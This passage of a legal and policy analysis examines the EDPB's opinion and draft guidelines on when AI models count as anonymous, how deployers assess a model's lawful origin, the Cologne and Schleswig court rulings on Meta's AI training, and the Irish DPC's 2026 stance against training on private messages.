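The guidelines' treatment of inferences may help developers more. The most relevant of their three criteria for AI models is "No Inference", which a model fails if someone can use it to infer something specific and meaningful about a person. Inferences that come from knowledge about the population at large do not count. To tell the difference, paragraph 71 suggests comparing a version produced with the person's records to one produced without them.

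A model might state that a named teacher in Lyon probably speaks French. A version trained without any data about the teacher would very likely give the same answer, so the inference does not depend on that data. If only the original model produces the teacher's phone number, that output does depend on the data. This comparison is a fairer standard than paragraph 38 of the opinion, under which a correct guess might have counted against the developer. But developers cannot feasibly retrain a large language model for each of 10 million people, so they need tests that approximate the comparison. The guidelines are also still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026.

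### What a failed attack proves

In paragraph 55 of the opinion, the Board treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A model that resists those attacks may still be vulnerable to others. ChatGPT seemed to resist the extraction methods that researchers had used on earlier models, but Nasr and colleagues found another that worked.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, by Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE (2026), points out that an attack may fail because the model is safe or because the test was too weak to detect a leak. It gives the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Run on 1,000 training records, the test would produce about one false alarm even if nothing leaked, and a few genuine leaks would not stand out.

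Such a test is far too weak to show the one-in-a-million rate that the earlier illustration needs. If a developer attacks 1,000 randomly chosen records and extracts nothing, it can be 95% confident only that the attack's average success rate is below about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times that rate. Showing a rate below one in a million would take roughly three million failed attempts, and the developer would still know only an average. Brännvall and colleagues also argue that tests gain their statistical power by pooling many records, so they reveal little about any one person.

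They call on developers to validate re-identification tests as other regulated fields validate measurements. A test report should state the smallest leak the method can detect, whether it tends to over- or underestimate leaks, and how uncertain the result is. A tester can find this out by planting invented records in the training data and checking whether the attack recovers them. The report should also give results for the most vulnerable records. An authority could then judge whether a developer's evidence could support its claim, but it would still not know how small a risk is small enough, which they leave to lawyers to decide.

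Differential privacy offers stronger evidence because it limits each person's influence on the model, whatever attack someone later invents. For large models, a strict limit often makes the predictions too imprecise, so developers choose a looser one. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values for the limit. The problem is most serious for published weights, because a developer can restrict or withdraw an online service when a better attack appears but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

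*PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) sets out a compliance procedure for researchers who use social media data. Oh and colleagues consider true anonymisation of such data unachievable, because a user's contacts, communities and commenting habits can identify them even without a name. They advise researchers to start a data protection impact assessment before collecting anything and to keep updating it until they publish. They also find a gap in the law, because researchers may be allowed to build a dataset without knowing whether they can release a model trained on it. Their argument about anonymisation concerns the data, and a model may retain very little of any one record. But it does rule out the simplest solution, training only on anonymised posts.

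Lawyers had expected difficulty from the start. Kathryn Wynn of Pinsent Masons told TechRepublic that the requirements would make it hard for AI companies to claim anonymity. Jambert and De Cicco, from the Board's secretariat, wrote that "the bar is high". *Opinion European Data Protection Board*, a commentary from Erasmus University Rotterdam, asked for more clarity on the standard.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, worries more that legislators will weaken the rules than that the rules are too hard to apply. His October 2026 paper deals with models trained on personal data or on data that companies wrongly call anonymous. Lawgent, the Swedish law firm that commissioned the paper, summarises its conclusions in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). Korff finds that the GDPR already sets strict limits on automated decisions by AI, while the AI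 Act's additional limits depend heavily on enforcement. He sees no justification for the AI Act's exemptions for research and pre-market testing.

Korff also welcomes the withdrawal of a proposal in the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package to change the GDPR's definition of personal data, but warns that attempts to revive it continue. A narrower definition could make many more models legally anonymous without any change to the models. This would solve developers' problem of proving anonymity by removing protection from the people whose data was used in training.

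### What a company can check before it deploys a model

If a model still contains personal data, the deployer has to assess whether its developer trained it lawfully. The deployer might be, for example, a Dutch insurer that wants a language model to draft replies to customers' letters. The insurer could download an open model or pay to use one on the developer's servers.

That choice affects who is responsible. If the insurer downloads the weights, it holds any personal data they contain. If it uses the developer's servers, the two companies need to establish beforehand whether the developer acts on the insurer's behalf, for its own purposes or jointly with the insurer.

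The insurer should then ask whether the model is anonymous, because a convincing yes would make the rest of the inquiry unnecessary. Paragraph 58 of the opinion lists what a developer's documentation should ideally include, such as who tested the model, how and with what results, and what the developer tells deployers about remaining risks. The insurer can read this documentation but can hardly verify it. Without the training data, it cannot compare versions of the model trained with and without a person's records. If the model produces a stranger's name and address, the insurer may not be able to tell whether the model memorised or invented them, which Pesch notes is very hard without full access to the training data.

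If the developer cannot show anonymity, the insurer has to look into the model's origin. It should ask about the data's source and any finding of an infringement, and consider whether any of the data came from a data breach (paragraph 130). It can search for published decisions, but finding none proves little, because authorities have examined few models. It also cannot properly check the developer's balancing test without knowing what data the developer used and which safeguards worked. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) warns deployers not to rely blindly on an AI Act declaration of conformity, and there may be no declaration if the model is not part of a high-risk system.

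The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, has made a clear answer on lawful origin unlikely. Its *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025) found that the vast majority of generative models fall short on lawfulness. Developers scraped almost everything public on the internet, including sensitive data people had posted about others, so their models plausibly contain unlawfully collected data. Yet the AP does not consider it inherently unlawful for Dutch and European organisations to continue using these models.

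Hardly any deployers could use a large language model if they had to establish that every part of its training was lawful. The duty is workable only if it requires no more than reasonable inquiries, and the opinion supports that reading. The Board gives most weight to infringements that an authority or court has already found, because a deployer "could not ignore" them. The depth of the inquiry also depends on the risk to the people in the training data. The insurer's tool for drafting letters about premiums poses little risk to those people, who are mostly strangers whose posts a developer scraped. A tool that answers questions about named individuals would need much more scrutiny.

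This gives developers an incentive to disclose little, since their customers then have little to object to. The GDPR partly corrects this by making the deployer prove that its own processing is lawful, which is harder when the developer has disclosed little. But the opinion does not set a minimum amount of information that a deployer must obtain before using a model. A large insurer may be able to insist on test reports and a description of the data sources, while a small firm that downloads a free model has nobody to negotiate with.

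The insurer's position can also change after it has started using the model. If an authority orders the developer to erase data, the developer may have to notify the recipients, but may not know who downloaded an open model. National law can add limits. The Board mentions an Italian rule that prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection law, so the same model could cause more legal trouble for an Italian subsidiary than for its Dutch parent.

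### Whether anonymising a model cures unlawful training

The Board considers a scenario in which a developer anonymises an unlawfully trained model before anyone deploys it. This scenario is open to the objection that a developer could take data it had no right to use, remove the traces and keep a valuable product.

Anonymising the model does not make the training lawful, and anonymisation is also processing that needs a legal basis. In paragraph 38 of the new guidelines, the EDPB presumes that the legal basis for the preceding processing also covers anonymisation when both are part of one activity with the same purposes. That presumption would not provide a legal basis for a developer that had none for training.

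The deployer benefits more clearly, because it can run the model without answering for the earlier breach. This follows from the scope of the GDPR, which protects people through control over data that relates to them. If nobody can realistically obtain such data from the model, stopping a deployer from using it would do little for people's privacy. Under Hamburg's thesis, deployers of any language model would have had this advantage automatically, but the opinion limits it to models that can be shown to be anonymous.

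Under paragraph 35 of the guidelines, anonymous data becomes personal again if new techniques make the likelihood of identification significant. A deployer that had relied on anonymity would then be processing personal data from unlawful training, and would have to carry out the assessment it had been able to skip.

The objection is strongest on deterrence. An authority will find it harder to justify deleting a model as proportionate when the model no longer puts anyone's data at risk. The developer may then face only a fine, which could be worth paying if the model is profitable enough. The relative approach, under which a model can be anonymous for a deployer but not for its developer, could weaken deterrence further. A customer with limited access might escape the consequences of unlawful training even though the developer could still extract people's data.

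## How regulators, courts and developers used the opinion

Five months after the Board adopted the opinion, a German court relied on it to decide whether Meta could train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had not yet started training, so the court did not have to decide what should happen to an unlawfully trained model. The main disputes were over legitimate interest and special category data, and the opinion did not cover the latter.

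### Meta's second attempt

Meta had postponed its 2024 plan after the DPC and others objected. After the Board adopted the opinion, Meta took a revised plan to the DPC. The DPC gathered comments from other authorities and recommended further changes, and Meta added safeguards in response. On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would soon train on adults' public posts and comments, and on people's interactions with its AI features. It told users by email and in its apps that they could object, and set 27 May as the start date.

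noyb sent its cease-and-desist letter on 14 May, but a German consumer group had already gone to court. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May.

The DPC published a statement on Meta's plan on 21 May, the night before the hearing. In it, Pesch recounts, the DPC credited Meta with "significant measures and improvements" made on the regulator's recommendation. The DPC let Meta go ahead without formally finding the training lawful, and told the company to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards worked.

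The Cologne court refused the injunction on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25), and Meta began training four days later.

### The Cologne court's three steps

These were summary proceedings, in which a court decides quickly on limited evidence. Meta had to show only that the processing was more likely than not to be necessary. The application covered only users' posts, so the court did not rule on training with people's AI conversations.

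The court cited the opinion at the first step of the legitimate interest test. It reasoned that because the Board had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, the Board had also accepted the interest itself as legitimate. That goes a little further than the Board, which wants authorities to check the interest in each case. But the court did then examine Meta's stated plan to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and draft texts, all adapted to regional customs. This is close to the Board's example of a conversational agent.

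At the second step, necessity, the consumer association cited paragraph 75 of the opinion to argue that Meta could train on anonymised or synthetic data instead of posts. It also suggested using AI interactions. *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court accepted Meta's reply that such alternatives would produce an inferior product.

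The association also wanted Meta to justify every item of data. The court refused to set conditions that nobody could meet, because legitimate interest could then never support AI training. This is a good answer to the demand for item-by-item proof, but it does not settle whether Meta should have used one of the alternatives. The Board accepted only that some training can pass the test, and a company with a workable alternative can comply by using it.

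For the balancing test, the court took its criteria for people's expectations from paragraphs 93 and 94 of the opinion. It found that users who posted publicly from 26 June 2024 onwards had to expect AI training, because Meta had announced earlier that month that it would start on that date. The court found no such expectation for older posts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whom the court heard as Meta's local regulator, preferred a cutoff of 27 May 2025. The court also found that other AI companies' web scraping did not determine what Facebook users could reasonably expect.

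The court still ruled for Meta on the older posts. Users could object or make their posts private, and the court gave great weight to Meta's interest, partly because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. For people who appear in someone else's post and have no such control, the court relied on Meta's other safeguards and on its own view that specific harm was unlikely.

The opinion supports the court's use of mitigating measures in the balancing test. But the court also wrote that the Board had developed the measures over several months, partly with Meta's project in view, and that it saw no reason to depart from them. This came close to treating the opinion as approval of Meta's project, which the Board had never assessed. The Board had published a general list of optional safeguards, and the DPC had discussed Meta's particular measures with the company.

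### How Meta's safeguards compare with the Board's list

The opt-out, Meta's strongest safeguard, corresponds to the one the Board suggests in paragraph 102(b). Meta gave users about six weeks to object before training began, and the court found the objection form simple enough for an average user. This period also served the purpose of another measure the Board lists, a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it.

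An objection to Meta's AI training protected only what people had posted from their own accounts. Pesch found in September 2025 that, according to Meta's information page, the company could still train on personal data about objectors in other users' public posts. Schools, kindergartens and clubs could not object for their accounts. The parents of a child pictured on a kindergarten's public page therefore had to persuade the kindergarten to remove the photo or make it private.

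Meta's second safeguard, de-identification, resembles the Board's suggestion to replace real names and email addresses with invented ones. heise online's *Cologne ruling* lists full names, phone numbers, bank accounts, vehicle registrations and postal addresses among the data covered. Faces in photos stayed visible. The court accepted that the data was not anonymous, but had no doubt that the procedure reduced the overall risk.

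Unlike the other measures, the restriction to adults' public posts limits the plan itself instead of adding protection to it. It helps Meta under the Board's criteria for people's expectations but protects children less, since adults often post about them. The court acknowledged this and included the protection of minors in its assessment.

### Sensitive data without guidance from the Board

The court could not find an answer on special category data in the opinion. The posts were certain to include such data, and under the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on mixed datasets, this brought the whole training set within Article 9.

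The court applied the exception for data that people have manifestly made public when users had posted about themselves. A user who posts publicly about their own illness knows that anybody can read it. The exception does not cover a post about a friend's illness, because only the friend can give up the protection for that data.

To allow training on the friend's data, the court relied on a 2019 ruling on search engines. In that ruling, the Court of Justice held that the Article 9 prohibition applies to a search engine only once the person concerned makes a request and the operator has to examine it. The Cologne judges reasoned that, for untargeted AI training, the prohibition likewise needs "activation" by a request from the person affected. They added that a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data, and that EU legislators could not have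 intended this when they passed the AI Act.

The ruling is weakest where it narrows a prohibition in the GDPR. Legislators' silence in the AI Act is weak support for doing so, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, as the court itself noted. The comparison with search engines is also flawed in practice, because people can search for their own name and ask for a result to be removed, but they can hardly find out whether a friend's post about them is in a training set. The judges were unsure themselves, and wrote that they would consider asking the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

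Valentino Halim, a lawyer at the firm Oppenhoff, welcomed the result as business-friendly but told heise online that parts of the reasoning were quite surprising. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

### Pesch's objections and the defence of the ruling

Pesch's first objection concerns the DPC's one-page statement, which cited no provision of the GDPR and followed a consultation, not an investigation. According to her two sources from the hearing, the judges said they would probably have to agree with the DPC's assessment. In the written judgment, the court also considered itself in line with the DPC. The statement is poor evidence that the training was lawful, because the DPC was still waiting for a report on the company's safeguards and did not yet know whether they worked.

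Pesch also criticises the evidence from Meta. The judgment refers to formal declarations by a Meta product manager, which carry criminal penalties in Germany if they are false. Her sources told her that the declarations did not meet the formal requirements. She accepts that the court could have considered informal statements, but thinks it should then have explained why it trusted them. She does not suggest that the statements were false.

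Third, she argues that the judges misjudged the risk because they did not understand what Meta was building. The judgment describes a chat assistant and does not mention Llama, the general-purpose model behind it, which others can use for purposes such as hiring. Personal data is also easier to extract from Llama than from, say, a search function in Instagram. She is partly right. The court did record the Hamburg commissioner's distinction between AI that improves an existing service and a standalone model available to everyone, and placed Meta's project in the second group. But it used the distinction only to decide what users could expect. When it assessed the consequences for people, it set aside most harms from later use of the model as too hard to foresee.

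Pesch objects that the court let Meta process special category data on the basis of legitimate interest, which the GDPR does not allow. The court held more narrowly that Article 9's prohibition on processing such data did not yet apply. The effect is much the same for the friend in the earlier example, who has no protection under that article until they make a request.

The fullest defence of the ruling is Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025). The law firm does not say there whether it acted for Meta. It finds the ruling convincing and consistent with the opinion, and argues that Meta's safeguards and the size of the dataset make it unlikely that anyone could identify a particular person. The firm also says that many companies train on personal data without offering any way to object, and that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually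 impossible.

Freshfields is right that Meta offered more than many scrapers do, and Pesch concedes that Meta gave users more control than its rivals did. But the association wanted to stop one company from using its users' posts without their consent, and had not asked for a blanket ban. The opinion also cannot support the ruling on Article 9.

Other lawyers drew more cautious conclusions. BDK Advokati sees the judgment as proof that the GDPR leaves room for both strict and permissive readings, and thinks the choice between them depends largely on the interpreter's policy preferences. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, warns companies that the ruling is no "free pass" and that they still have to define their interest precisely, examine alternatives and offer an effective way to object.

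Nobody could appeal against the refusal of the injunction. PwC Legal explains that only main proceedings could clarify the law further, and that it was up to the consumer association to bring them. Max Schrems said in noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) that an applicant has to prove much more to get an interim injunction than to win an ordinary case. He warned that Meta could face damages claims from up to 400 million European users if a court eventually found the training unlawful.

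### Hamburg withdraws and Schleswig disagrees

Hamburg's data protection authority had meanwhile invoked the GDPR's urgency procedure against Meta. Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that the authority wanted to stop the company from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months, and had given it until 26 May to respond. Schrems found it odd that a court would credit Meta with following the regulators' guidelines while one of those regulators was taking action against it.

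On 27 May the Hamburg authority dropped its plan. Pesch reports that it cited the Cologne judgment and the wish for a consistent European position. The court had relied on the DPC and the Board, and Hamburg deferred to the court. Yet the Board had never examined Meta's plan, the DPC was still waiting for evidence about the safeguards, and the court had carried out only a summary review. Their agreement therefore supports Meta less than three independent assessments would have.

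A second German court soon reached a different view on sensitive data. SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, applied for an injunction on 27 June 2025, a month after training had begun. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed the application on 12 August because SOMI had waited too long. SOMI had known of Meta's plan since April and could have applied before the training started. Pesch finds this reasoning unconvincing because an application against training already under way differs from one against training that has only been announced.

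The Schleswig judges wrote in passing that Meta was very probably breaching Article 9 where users had posted sensitive data about people who had no account. They held that no balancing of interests can justify using such data. They added that, unlike with a search engine, not everyone affected can find out whether a model's training data includes information about them, which directly undermines Cologne's analogy. The Hamburg commissioner had dropped its urgency procedure but still took the same view of Article 9 at the hearing.

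The Schleswig court did not mention the opinion. Its remarks on Article 9 were not needed for the result and are not binding, while the Cologne court's reasoning on the same point was part of its decision. Still, both courts worked quickly, and the Schleswig court's reading fits the wording of Article 9 better.

As Reed Smith summarises them, the Board's July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping would tolerate incidental collection of sensitive data if the developer has safeguards. This would avoid the total ban that the Cologne court feared, but the developer would have to act from the start. Under the court's approach, the developer can wait for a request, though the people affected may never learn that their data is in the training set.

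In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the law to state that the development and operation of AI can rest on legitimate interest. Developers would still have to pass a balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. The amendment would write the Board's main conclusion into law and require an opt-out that the Board only suggests. Another amendment would create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. A court would then not need the analogy with search engines. Freshfields welcomed the package as a step towards legal clarity.

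### A firmer line on private messages

The dispute in 2025 was about public posts. By late 2026, companies were building AI agents that connect to a person's email and messaging accounts, and several planned to train models on what the agents found there. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened, as it explained in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026. It called AI training on private communications a serious intrusion for users and non-users, and declared that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR". The companies, which the DPC did not name, promised not to train models on private communications.

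The problem had already appeared on a smaller scale in Meta's 2025 terms. Pesch noted that Meta promised not to train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. One participant could therefore expose what the others had written. An agent with access to a whole inbox exposes the messages of everyone who has written to its owner, and most of those people will not know the agent exists.

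The DPC's position is firmer than the Board's case-by-case approach in the opinion. The DPC did not mention the opinion or set out the three-step test, but the Board's criteria lead to much the same result. Private messages are not public, and their senders chose a confidential channel and often have no relationship with the company that runs the agent. An opt-out for the agent's owner does not help the other people in the conversation, and the owner cannot consent on their behalf.

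A categorical rule is also easier to apply. A company considering such training knows the DPC's answer without having to predict how a regulator will weigh a dozen factors. Industry groups had asked for this kind of clarity in 2024, though they wanted a different answer.

The DPC was less strict about special category data. It told the companies they may not use the data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", but did not explain what full compliance requires. Several companies promised not to use such data, and talks with the DPC were continuing.

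The DPC secured these promises before the training began, as it had secured changes to Meta's plan in 2025. Early intervention protects people sooner than a fine imposed years later, which is especially important because developers have limited ability to remove data from a trained model. But a published statement contains far less reasoning than a formal decision. Outsiders cannot see which facts the DPC considered or how it would treat a company that refused, and other authorities have little guidance if they want to apply the same rule.
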